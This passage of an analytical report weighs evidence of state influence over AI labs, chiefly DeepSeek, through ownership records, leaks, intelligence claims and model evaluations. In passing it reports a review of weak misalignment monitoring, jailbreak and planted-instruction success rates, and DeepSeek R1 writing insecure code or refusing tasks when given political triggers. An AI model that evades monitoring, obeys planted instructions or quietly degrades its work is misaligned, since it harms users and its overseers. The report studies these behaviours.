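DeepSeek was more cooperative in South Korea a few weeks later. It admitted that it had not given Korean privacy law enough attention, appointed a local representative and suspended new downloads of its app. In April the Korean regulator announced that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts without their consent to a Chinese cloud company linked to ByteDance, and that it had since stopped. This cooperation would be hard to explain if the Chinese state had forbidden DeepSeek to discuss user data with foreign regulators. The company may have learned from Italy,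 or cared more about the Korean market.

In May 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to either meet European rules on sending data to China, stop the transfers, or withdraw its app. DeepSeek did not comply. In June the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, saying the company had not provided convincing evidence that German users' data was protected in China to European standards. DeepSeek may have been unwilling to provide that evidence, or it may have had none, because Chinese law gives the security services broad access to data and a company can't promise to prevent it.

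Of the three cases, that last possibility comes closest to a lab being legally unable to answer. It concerns what Chinese law allows, however, not a secret order to DeepSeek. No public case has confirmed that the law kept an AI lab from disclosing a security service's demand.

American law offers a partial remedy for user data by letting companies publish, in broad numerical bands, how many national security requests they receive.

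### What an outside reviewer found in Anthropic's risk report

A lab can also publish a long and serious report that leaves out some of the most important evidence. Anthropic argued that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. The American evaluation group METR examined that claim in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026).

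METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm. It was much less confident in the company's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report, which led METR to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, since examples of failed monitoring could teach people how to evade it. But people who read only the public report would have been too confident in the monitoring.

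Outsiders know about the problem because Anthropic let a critic see the private material and publish a judgement on it, so the problem doesn't make Anthropic less open than DeepSeek. DeepSeek's internally documented margin of safety could be more or less convincing than Anthropic's withheld examples, but so far the company hasn't promised to show it to anyone who could assess it.

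## Ownership records, leaks and intelligence claims about state influence

Labs seldom describe their ties to governments, so outsiders infer them from company registries, leaks, purchase records and the accusations of rival states. Most of this evidence supports only the claim that a state body uses a lab's models, that officials are aware of what the lab does, or that they can influence its staff. Articles about DeepSeek often present all of it as evidence that Beijing controls the company, which is a stronger claim. Registry entries, which anyone can look up, are much easier to check than the claims of anonymous sources, which readers have to take on trust.

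### The leak about Unit 8200's model

A security service that builds its own model controls it, so the main doubt is whether reports of such a model are true. For Unit 8200, the reports come from one joint investigation, which the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published in March 2025. Other outlets repeated its claims, but such articles add no further evidence. The Jerusalem Post, for example, cited the investigation when it reported that the unit had trained the model on Palestinian and Lebanese Arabic so that it could answer questions about people under surveillance.

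The strongest evidence is the public talk by the project's self-described lead. People in the audience could confirm what he said, and he had no obvious reason to invent it. *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data*, the Guardian's report as carried by the Irish Examiner, identifies him as a former military intelligence technologist. The unnamed sources are harder to check, but they agree with him.

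This is good evidence that the unit built the model and trained it on intercepted conversations, but it does little to establish how well the model works or whether anyone independent has tested it. Those questions matter because +972 Magazine warned that the tool could speed up arrests.

Agencies sometimes disclose such systems themselves. In 2023 a CIA official, Randy Nixon, told Bloomberg that the agency was building its own chatbot to search public sources. His account is easier to confirm than the Israeli case, but the CIA could choose what to mention.

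### How much of DeepSeek the state owns

Press reports give the state's share of DeepSeek's 2026 funding as 2 percent, 18.8 percent, more than a fifth and 27 percent. Most are compatible because they describe different rounds of funding. They are shares of the money raised, and the state's share of the company is much smaller.

The percentages in the table come from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, as relayed by UDN's *DeepSeek第二輪千億融資細節曝光！騰訊寧王領跑 吸引30家投資人入場*. The last two rows are calculated from these percentages and the reported valuations, about 400 billion yuan after the first round and 615.5 billion after the second.

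| | First round (June) | Second round (November) | Both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money raised | About 51 billion yuan | 105.5 billion yuan | About 156.5 billion yuan |
| State-backed share of the money | 2% | 27% | 18.8% |
| State-backed money | About 1 billion yuan | About 28.5 billion yuan | About 29.5 billion yuan |
| Stake in DeepSeek that this would buy | About 0.25% | About 4.6% | Just under 5% |

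The figures are consistent, since 29.5 billion is 18.8 percent of 156.5 billion. The claim of "more than a fifth" comes from World Journal's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄* and probably refers to the second round or is based on a different count of state investors. BGR's *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* wrongly puts the state-backed AI fund's $150 million in the same round as the 27 percent. The fund paid that money in June, when the state's share was 2 percent.

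According to the registry, the outside investors' partnership owns 17.265 percent of DeepSeek's main company, and China Mobile's investment arm owns 7.65 percent of the partnership, which gives China Mobile an indirect stake of about 1.3 percent in DeepSeek. But the valuations and deal terms come from leaks. Reuters could not verify the details of the first round, and DeepSeek did not respond to questions, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*.

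Liang Wenfeng, the founder, still holds about 67.42 percent directly and indirectly, according to 程. He also owns 99 percent of the company that manages the investors' partnership. His direct stake was a poor guide to his power. The registry listed it as 1 percent until the spring of 2026, when it rose to 34 percent. World Journal's *DeepSeek增資 創辦人梁文鋒持股從1％飆至34％* reported that he had all the votes through other entities.

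The state-backed AI fund, which kept its voting rights, was also exempt from the five-year ban on selling that bound the other investors, according to HK01's *美媒：DeepSeek完成首輪逾¥500億融資 特殊架構保梁文鋒控權*. But Mint reported that the fund had planned to lead the first round and ended up with a far smaller part. Liang led the round himself with about 20 billion yuan, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). Some state investors stayed out of the second round because they wouldn't accept the partnership structure.

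This is close to a recorded disagreement between DeepSeek and parts of the state, and Liang seems to have got his way, which is mild evidence against state control. But the fund may have had its own reasons to invest less, and a founder who can set the terms of a share sale might still obey a state instruction about a model.

DeepSeek could soon have to reveal more about who owns and controls it. It has reportedly hired CITIC Securities, one of its state-backed investors, to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market. A prospectus would normally describe the main shareholders and any special voting rights, which would be much better evidence than leaks about the deal.

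Other reported ties are weaker. Homeland Security Newswire's *China’s DeepSee Has Close Ties to Beijing* carried an investigation by Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government. The investigation found that High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had "high-tech enterprise" status, and that Liang had given Premier Li Qiang his opinion on a draft government report in January 2025. Both facts are easy to confirm, but hundreds of thousands of Chinese companies have that status, and Liang was one of several guests at the meeting from business, science, culture and sport. The meeting is evidence that senior officials knew about DeepSeek and wanted it to succeed.

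### Special shares and party committees

Chinese officials have used "special management shares", often called golden shares, in several internet companies. Typically, a state investor buys about 1 percent of a subsidiary and gets a seat on its board.

In 2021 a company owned by three state bodies, including a fund that China's internet regulator had helped to set up, bought 1 percent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which now develops the Doubao AI models. The company also appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. In 2023 a company belonging to the same fund bought 1 percent of an Alibaba subsidiary in Guangzhou. Registry filings recorded both purchases. TikTok, which ByteDance founded, has said the ByteDance stake was for Chinese media licensing and had no bearing on business outside China.

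These shares are fairly good evidence of state influence over online content in China. They are weaker evidence of influence over model training, because one director can be outvoted unless the company's articles give him a veto. They also point to the internet regulator rather than a security service. The AI fund's stake in DeepSeek looks somewhat similar, but the reports on the deal mention no board seat or veto.

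Party committees are even more common. Communist Party rules call for a party organization in any company with at least three party members, and Chinese company law requires companies to support the organization's activities. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu all have one. In state-owned companies, the committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In private companies, its role varies, and it may do little more than run study sessions.

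Almost every large Chinese company has a party committee, so the presence of one doesn't show whether the state controls a lab. Minutes of a committee discussing whether to release a model would be strong evidence of state control, but no such minutes from an AI lab seem to be public.

### G42 and Sber

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the United Arab Emirates' national security adviser and the president's brother, chairs G42, so he can influence the company without going through a ministry or a minority shareholder. Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, has a seat on the board.

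Tahnoon's positions as chairman and security adviser are public record. They are much stronger evidence of control than a 5 percent stake held by telecom operators, because he could act on a security concern without asking another official to contact the company. Outsiders might also be unable to tell in which role he had made a decision.

No public record shows that Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE national security adviser who chairs G42, changed what a G42 model learned or concealed. The best-known change in the company's behaviour followed pressure from a foreign government, the United States. G42 sold its stakes in Chinese companies and began removing Chinese equipment to keep its access to American technology.

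In Russia, the state owns 50 percent plus one share of Sber, the country's largest bank and the developer of the GigaChat language model. That gives the government enough votes to choose most of the board, so its legal control is clearer than in any of the Chinese examples. The finance ministry exercises the state's shareholder rights, so evidence that the FSB decides what goes into GigaChat would have to come from a source other than ownership records, such as an order or a former employee.

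### American contracts and board members

American AI labs have ties to military and intelligence agencies that would attract attention if the labs were Chinese. In June 2024 OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, who had been director of the NSA until that February, to its board and its safety and security committee. A year later the US Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its reserve, including Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer. In mid-2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic contracts worth up to $200 million each.

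The companies or the government announced all of these, so nobody disputes them. The contracts are evidence that the military uses the models. Nakasone's appointment suggests possible influence, since he presumably has contacts at the NSA and may share its worldview, but a retired director can't give orders on his old agency's behalf. Weil's case differs slightly because he held a military rank while working for a lab. The army described the role as part-time technical advice, and there is no evidence that anyone used it to direct OpenAI's products.

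If DeepSeek's head of product had a commission in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), American officials would surely cite it as evidence of military control. A military commission should count for about as much in the United States as in China, with some allowance for how easily each company could refuse an improper request. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is evidence that a $200 million contract doesn't guarantee that a company will obey.

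### Travel curbs and checks on investors

In March 2025 The Information reported that High-Flyer was holding the passports of some DeepSeek researchers. It also reported that officials in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, were screening potential investors before they could meet the company's leaders.

By 2026 the government and DeepSeek appeared to have switched roles. Bloomberg's sources said government agencies had imposed the travel approvals, while the new checks on investors appeared in the terms of DeepSeek's own share sale. HK01 said these checks were meant to identify who was really behind each investing fund and prevent unknown parties from acquiring shares.

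It is hard to establish who ordered these measures. High-Flyer may have collected passports because officials asked it to, or because it was a hedge fund with valuable code and feared losing staff. DeepSeek may have copied the officials' earlier screening of investors, or its lawyers may have been preparing for a stock market listing, for which Chinese regulators expect a company to identify the people behind its shareholders. The Chinese government has also moved to limit American investment in sensitive technology firms, which would give any Chinese lab a reason to check its investors.

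The travel approvals are better evidence of state influence than the passports, because the sources attributed the approvals to government agencies. The curbs don't seem to target DeepSeek in particular. They also affect Alibaba's staff, and officials choose people by their importance to the country, not just by seniority or employer, according to The Straits Times. China has long imposed similar limits on nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state firms, according to Bloomberg's September report in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, but their use at private companies is new.

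Academics who commented on the curbs saw them mainly as a way to keep talent. In ACS's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales found them unsurprising given the enormous salaries on offer in the United States. Niusha Shafiabady of the Australian Catholic University thought China might be protecting abilities it already had. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) linked September's exit-ban rules to the technology race with the United States.

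This explanation is convincing, but a rule meant to keep engineers in the country could also be used to punish them. An official who can block a researcher's family holiday has some influence over that researcher, even if he never mentions the lab's models. All the reports of travel approvals rely on anonymous sources.

### Military and police use of DeepSeek

The clearest evidence that the Chinese state uses DeepSeek's models comes from the tenders that some military units publish. Reuters reported in October 2025 that it had seen a dozen PLA tenders from that year mentioning DeepSeek and only one mentioning Alibaba's Qwen. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had also presented a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek. Local police forces have advertised tools built on the company's models, mostly for sorting information and drafting documents.

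In June 2025, a senior US State Department official told Reuters that procurement records for the PLA and related organizations mentioned DeepSeek more than 150 times. The official also claimed that the company willingly supported China's military and intelligence services and shared user information with Beijing's surveillance apparatus. Reuters could not independently verify the procurement data. An outsider with copies of those records could check the count, but the official gave no public evidence for the claim about user data.

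A tender that mentions DeepSeek doesn't necessarily involve the company, because the model's weights are public and a contractor can install them on a military network without telling DeepSeek. In 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the PLA had similarly used Meta's Llama to build a military chatbot, but this didn't imply that the PLA controlled Meta.

The licence for some of DeepSeek's earlier models prohibited military use, but the company released R1 under a standard open-source licence without that restriction. Officials might have wanted the change, but a commercial motive is at least as plausible, because standard licences are popular with developers and rarely restrict who can use a product.

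More useful evidence would show who the supplier was and what work it did. If DeepSeek had signed the contract and sent engineers to adapt a model, that would be evidence of a direct relationship, but only one between a supplier and a customer. A contract that gave the PLA a say over the models DeepSeek releases to everyone else would be evidence of control.

### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

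Each year the Pentagon must publish a list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. The June 2026 list named 188 companies, up from about 130, according to Mint's *Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are now US-designated military companies in a blacklist*. It also gave a reason for listing each company. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the only earlier list to do so was a February version that the Pentagon withdrew.

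The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives brief reasons for designating Alibaba and Baidu. It describes Alibaba as "indirectly affiliated" with the body that supervises state assets, and as a contributor to China's defence industry because it is affiliated with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Baidu's entry is nearly identical. Neither entry explains what the affiliation consists of. The ministry regulates much of China's technology sector, so almost any large AI developer will have dealings with it.

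The Pentagon's entry for Qihoo 360, a cybersecurity company that also develops language models, does name a security service. It lists the company as affiliated with the Ministry of State Security, again without details. Qihoo has been a technical supporter of the vulnerability database run by an arm of that ministry, so the affiliation could mean that it routinely reports software flaws, or that it has a much closer relationship. Of all the entries for AI developers, this is probably the one most worth following up.

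The Pentagon's list does not include DeepSeek or its registered company in Hangzhou, but it does include several of DeepSeek's investors, among them Tencent, the battery maker CATL, China Mobile and China Telecom. If indirect affiliation is enough, the Pentagon could probably justify adding DeepSeek without new evidence about how the company makes decisions.

Courts have not required much proof. In September 2025 a federal judge upheld the Pentagon's listing of the drone maker DJI, even though he disagreed with parts of its case. He gave the Pentagon "significant deference", partly because DJI's ownership was hard to discern, according to PetaPixel's *DJI Loses Its Lawsuit Against the Pentagon* (2025). In 2021, however, another judge blocked the listing of the phone maker Xiaomi under an earlier law. The Pentagon had based that listing largely on the company's investment plans and an award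 to its founder.

Alibaba says it is not a military company and is not part of any strategy to merge civilian and military technology, according to a statement in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Alibaba rejects allegation as ‘no basis’*, 2025). It sued in June 2026 to be removed from the Pentagon's China blacklist. In October a judge granted it an injunction, but only against a rule that penalised Pentagon contractors for sharing lobbyists with Alibaba. The company remains on the list while its main case continues, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*.

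### The House committee's report on DeepSeek

In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *DeepSeek Unmasked*. Its subtitle called DeepSeek the party's latest tool for spying, stealing and getting around export controls, which is a claim that the party controls the company. The committee's main accusations were that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China, slants its answers to suit the party, copied American models, and trained on Nvidia chips it shouldn't have had.

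The accusation about data is the easiest to check. DeepSeek's privacy policy stated that it stored data in China. The committee also pointed to a connection with China Mobile, which the security company Feroot had found in the code of DeepSeek's web login page. Independent experts confirmed for the Associated Press that the code was there. Testers saw no data go to China Mobile when they logged in from North America, but they couldn't rule it out for other users. The code is evidence of a possible route for the data, but there is no evidence that an agency asked for it.

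The committee relied heavily on what OpenAI had told it for its claim about copying, and on press reports and outside estimates for its claim about chips. Either claim could be true even if no official was involved, because a private company would have its own reasons to copy a stronger rival and buy the best chips it could get. Slanted answers are better evidence of state influence, but Chinese law requires them of every public chatbot.

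China's foreign ministry had already answered the general accusation in February 2025, when several governments were restricting DeepSeek. A spokesperson said Beijing had never required companies to collect or store data illegally, and never would. Chinese law lets security officers demand a great deal of data, so this statement could be accurate even if they had obtained DeepSeek's user logs.

### The American advisory on copied models

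In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models without permission, in an advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. Developers often do this legitimately, for example to make a smaller version of their own model.

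According to the agencies, the companies collected billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through millions of requests. They shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and bought access through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hid where the requests came from. MiniMax allegedly tried to make Anthropic's coding tool act as if it were a MiniMax product.

The advisory is unusually detailed. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) notes that it lists the American models each company targeted, which lets outsiders check some of its claims. One claim, as written, conflicts with the models' release dates. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek copied models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, and Anthropic didn't release Claude Sonnet 4.5 until late September.

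The agencies also wrote that DeepSeek used this material to train R1 and V3, but the original versions of both were public by January 2025. The agencies may have meant later updates and put the wrong end date on the campaign. That wouldn't undermine the general accusation, which fits what American labs had reported, but it is a reason to be careful with claims in the advisory that outsiders can't check against a public date.

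One such claim is that the copying took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The passages that accuse the companies contain no evidence for this. In formal US intelligence assessments, "likely" means a probability of roughly 55 to 80 percent. If the agencies used the word that way, they allowed a roughly 20 to 45 percent chance that Beijing didn't know.

Even certainty that Chinese officials knew of the alleged copying would be weak evidence of state involvement, because they could have learned of it from a newspaper. Moon (2026) reports in *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* that OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly made similar accusations before the advisory. Officials' awareness would matter more if they had known before the public did, or had helped the companies avoid detection. Moon also notes that xAI, an American company, had used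 OpenAI's output, so copying a rival is itself poor evidence that a state is involved.

Some evidence suggests that at least one Chinese agency was uncomfortable with what the labs were doing. About two weeks after the advisory, Gizmodo reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' queries to Anthropic's Claude, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. If the regulator had approved of the practice all along, it would have had little reason to investigate. But it may have been reacting to the advisory, and other parts of the government could have known more than it did.

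DeepSeek had responded to an earlier version of the accusation during the peer review of its R1 paper in *Nature*. Its researchers said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but accepted that the underlying model might have picked up AI-generated text from the web. The advisory's accusation is broader, covering more models and a longer period. Beijing has accused the United States of taking Chinese AI capabilities, according to the AFP report in The New Indian Express.

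The best evidence about the copying is probably in the American companies' logs, which outsiders can't see. The companies have a commercial interest in the accusation, and the NSA works with some of them. An independent reviewer could examine a sample of the logs in confidence and confirm the number of requests, the accounts and the dates. This could settle whether the copying happened, though it wouldn't show what anyone in Beijing knew.

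The agencies also recommended that American labs subtly alter their models' answers to suspected copiers. This would make copying less useful, but it could also mislead auditors, because a researcher who sends a model thousands of automated questions might look like a copier. The recommendation is a public case of a security service encouraging labs, though not ordering them, to change their models' answers to certain users without informing those users.

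### How much passport collection proves

The report that High-Flyer collected passports sounds like strong evidence that the state controls DeepSeek. Its strength depends on how likely the company would be to collect passports if the state controlled DeepSeek, compared with how likely if it didn't. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how far the evidence should change someone's mind.

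Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that officials decide what DeepSeek trains, releases or conceals. She thinks a controlled lab would collect passports 60 percent of the time, while an independent Chinese lab with valuable secrets might do so 40 percent of the time, since it would also worry about rivals hiring its researchers. Passport collection is therefore 1.5 times as likely at a controlled lab. If she learned that DeepSeek collects passports, her odds would rise from 1:9 to 1.5:9, which raises her estimate from 10 to about 14 percent.

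All the numbers here are invented, but they make it easier to compare passport collection with other evidence that might turn up.

| Evidence | Chance if the state controls the lab | Chance if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | A 10% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company collected passports, and nobody knows who ordered it | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 14% |
| A government agency ordered the collection at many labs | 50% | 25% | 2 | 18% |
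| A security service ordered it at this lab alone | 20% | 2% | 10 | 53% |
| Leaked messages in which officials tell the lab to change a model | 5% | 0.05% | 100 | 92% |

The leaked messages are by far the best evidence of state control in the table. They would be rare even if the state controlled the lab, because most such messages would never leak, but they would be much rarer if it didn't.

The passports, the travel approvals and the rule for families may all come from the same policy of keeping AI talent in China, so multiplying their ratios as if they were independent would be a mistake. Someone who gave each a ratio of 1.5 would reach about 27 percent, mostly by counting the same fact three times.

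The 40 percent estimate matters most and is the easiest to improve. An investigator could ask former employees whether High-Flyer held staff passports when it was only a hedge fund, and whether Chinese companies of little interest to the state do the same. If the practice were old and common, the ratio would fall close to 1. The ratio would rise if High-Flyer began doing this only after an official visited in early 2025, although the visit might have been about leaks rather than what DeepSeek was training.

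## Tests of released models for signs of state influence

Outsiders can study a released model without a leak from the lab. Testers have questioned Chinese models many times and agree that the models often refuse political questions or answer them with Beijing's official position, but the reason is harder to establish.

### What open weights let testers do

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains how CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examines Chinese models. The centre downloads the weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and runs them on cloud servers it controls, so neither Z.ai nor DeepSeek sees its questions. To check that it is running a model correctly, the centre first reproduces some of the developer's published results.

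Outsiders can also use the weights to check a lab's claims. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was roughly level with American models that were two months old. When CAISI (2026) ran the weights on a wider set of tests, some of them not public, V4 Pro performed more like an American model that was eight months old.

Released weights come without the training data, and testing them does not show how versions that the lab kept for itself or gave to a single customer behave. *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* reports differences between the online and downloadable versions of Moonshot's Kimi. Running a model on another company's servers can also affect the results. Anzen Research, which audited Kimi K3, cautioned that some of its refusal figures partly measure the hosting provider's behaviour.

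### CAISI's score for agreement with the party

CAISI first published its political test in a September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek. In the test, CAISI asks a model questions on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) and checks each answer against a list of party talking points. Each answer's score is the percentage of the talking points for that question that it agrees with. For example, an answer about Taiwan that agreed with one of five talking points would score 20 percent. The "CCP alignment score" is the average across all the questions.

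CAISI reported that, overall, DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 scored 5 percent in English and 12 percent in Chinese on this measure, against 2 to 3 percent for the American models.

CAISI expanded the question set before it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025. Kimi scored about 26 percent in Chinese and 7 percent in English, with minimal scores in Spanish and Arabic. Its Chinese score was about the same as that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

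Kimi's score of 26 in Chinese and DeepSeek V3.1's score of 12 come from different question sets, and CAISI warns against comparing them, so they don't show that Kimi is about twice as slanted. If the added questions were more sensitive than the old ones, V3.1 would also have scored higher with them included.

Comparing scores over time has the same problem. The results above don't show Chinese models' alignment with the party deepening with every new model, although a Just Security article in favor of restricting those models said CAISI had found this. R1-0528 came out in May 2025, before both V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, and CAISI still ranked it as the most censored that December. CAISI's 2026 evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 don't settle the matter, because they include no political score.

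### Weak safeguards are a different problem

The same evaluations also tested how easily the models could be misused. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions that a third party had planted in their work. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyberattacks.

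These figures measure how easily anyone can misuse a model. A lab that did little safety training would get similar results whether or not a state controlled it. Weak safeguards would also be of doubtful use to a security service, since criminals and rival agencies could exploit them just as easily. Weak safeguards aren't common to all Chinese labs, either. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2, although its developer, Z.ai, is subject to the same government as DeepSeek.

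### European tests on Ukraine and other foreign subjects

Three European assessments from early 2026 looked at subjects beyond Chinese domestic politics. One of them, the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions*, prints sample answers from DeepSeek. When the service asked about Russia's attack on Ukraine without mentioning China, Beijing's talking points made up about 80 percent of the answer. DeepSeek described the killings in Bucha vaguely, then responded that it could not answer when asked directly whether Russia had committed crimes there.

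In one answer about the war, DeepSeek used "we" when giving China's position. The Estonian service took this as a sign that the model copies its answers from official statements. That may well be right, but a model could also learn this usage from foreign ministry press conferences in its training data without anyone intending it. The chapter doesn't give the model version or the number of questions, so nobody can repeat the test or tell how typical the printed answers are.

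*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by the Slovak think tank CEIAS, followed up the Estonian finding with a larger experiment. CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan, first in English and then in Mandarin. Anthropic's Claude scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much unnecessary material about China had displaced discussion of the country in question. For example, when the researcher asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 began with Australia but soon moved on to the leadership of the Communist Party.

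The table shows how often answers on the ten most sensitive topics scored 2 or 3, meaning that China had substantially displaced the subject.

| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | About 14% | About 14% |
| Average | 24% | 59% |

A question's topic affected the answers much more than the country's relations with Beijing did. Questions about food or geography got normal answers, except for Taiwan, where even a question about the national cuisine could produce a statement that Taiwan belongs to China. The test's main weakness is that CEIAS used OpenRouter, a service that passes questions to various hosts. Hosts can add instructions or run altered versions of the models, so they may have caused some differences between models. CEIAS also asked each question only once per model and language.

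The China Media Project, a research group, carried out the second of the three European assessments with funding from the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency. *Guided Intelligence*, by Colville, Yang and colleagues, tested models from ten companies, including some that other developers had built on Chinese models. It found none "completely free of Chinese information guidance", the Chinese Communist Party's practice of steering public opinion. A model would presumably fail that standard by giving one guided answer, and the study was qualitative, so it doesn't show how often users would get such answers.

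They also tested "uncensored" versions of DeepSeek's model, which outside developers had altered to stop them refusing questions. These versions still gave guided answers, so a count of refusals would miss part of the slant. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a similar shift in models that handle images as well as text.

The third test, by the non-profit Policy Genome, covered four Western systems (Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok), China's DeepSeek and Alice, the assistant from Russia's Yandex (Euronews, 2026). The researcher asked each one seven questions about the war in Ukraine in English, Ukrainian and Russian. Alice endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 86 percent of its Russian answers and refused to answer 86 percent of the English questions, or six of seven in each case, the researcher wrote in the Kyiv Independent.

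Six out of seven is still a striking result. The researcher also reported, in the European Leadership Network's *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, that Russian AI censors truthful answers in real time. If Alice generated a truthful answer that was then removed, the censorship probably came from a filter on Yandex's service. That would make Yandex responsible for the filter, but it wouldn't show whether the FSB had asked for it.

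### The study of 145 questions on Chinese politics

The most careful comparison of Chinese and foreign models is *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), by the political scientists Pan and Xu. They drew 145 questions from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. They put these questions to nine models, generally in 100 separate conversations per question.

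When asked questions in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused about 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek's 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The non-Chinese models, from OpenAI and Meta, refused at most 2.8 percent of the time. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, against 6 to 10 percent for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology.

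That last answer could be an ordinary error by a model trained on little text about Liu. The refusals are harder to explain that way. The censorship can be clumsy, though. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

Most of the models date from 2023 and the questions from June of that year, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current models. The study also used APIs and didn't systematically test consumer apps. In manual tests, Pan and Xu saw Ernie Bot's app delete whole conversations after certain questions.

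### CrowdStrike's finding about flawed code

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) looked for political effects in coding tasks with no political content. The researchers gave 50 tasks to DeepSeek's R1 while varying a short description of the customer, such as "based in Tibet" or "run by the Falun Gong". They used 121 descriptions and ran every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. They ran the raw weights themselves, so filters on DeepSeek's app could not have affected the results.

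R1's code had serious security flaws in 19 percent of cases when the prompt did not describe the customer, and in 27.2 percent when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike called this an increase of almost 50 percent, but the relative increase is 43 percent, or about 8 percentage points. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, in 45 percent of cases. Sometimes it planned the whole task in its reasoning and then refused.

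There are several innocent explanations for the flawed code:

- **Training that spread too far.** CrowdStrike's own suggestion is that pro-party training taught R1 to associate words like "Uyghurs" with something bad, and that this made its work worse in general. Researchers call this kind of spillover emergent misalignment. Nobody would have had to teach the model to write insecure code.
- **Luck.** Each description got 250 answers. If the 19 percent baseline also comes from 250 answers, a rough calculation suggests that chance alone would produce a gap as large as the Tibet one about 3 percent of the time. With 120 other descriptions to compare, a few such gaps would be expected. But CrowdStrike also found significantly worse code with mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, and a pattern like that is harder to put down to luck.
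- **Errors in the scoring.** An AI model judged the code. It was 91 percent accurate on the 85 answers that a person also checked, which is too small a sample to rule out the judge being harsher on code that mentions Tibet.

CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 specifically to produce insecure code, and that seems right. Chinese intelligence would have an obvious interest in Tibetan and Uyghur groups getting weak software, but the flaws look poorly suited to spying. In one test, R1 built a website for a Uyghur group and left its administration page open to any visitor, which a competent reviewer would notice immediately.

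### Three possible causes

The slant in these models' answers could come from training data that includes text shaped by the state, from training to satisfy China's published content rules, or from a hidden instruction. Each cause would tend to produce a different pattern in the answers.

| Cause | Across languages | Across versions | Across developers |
|---|---|---|---|
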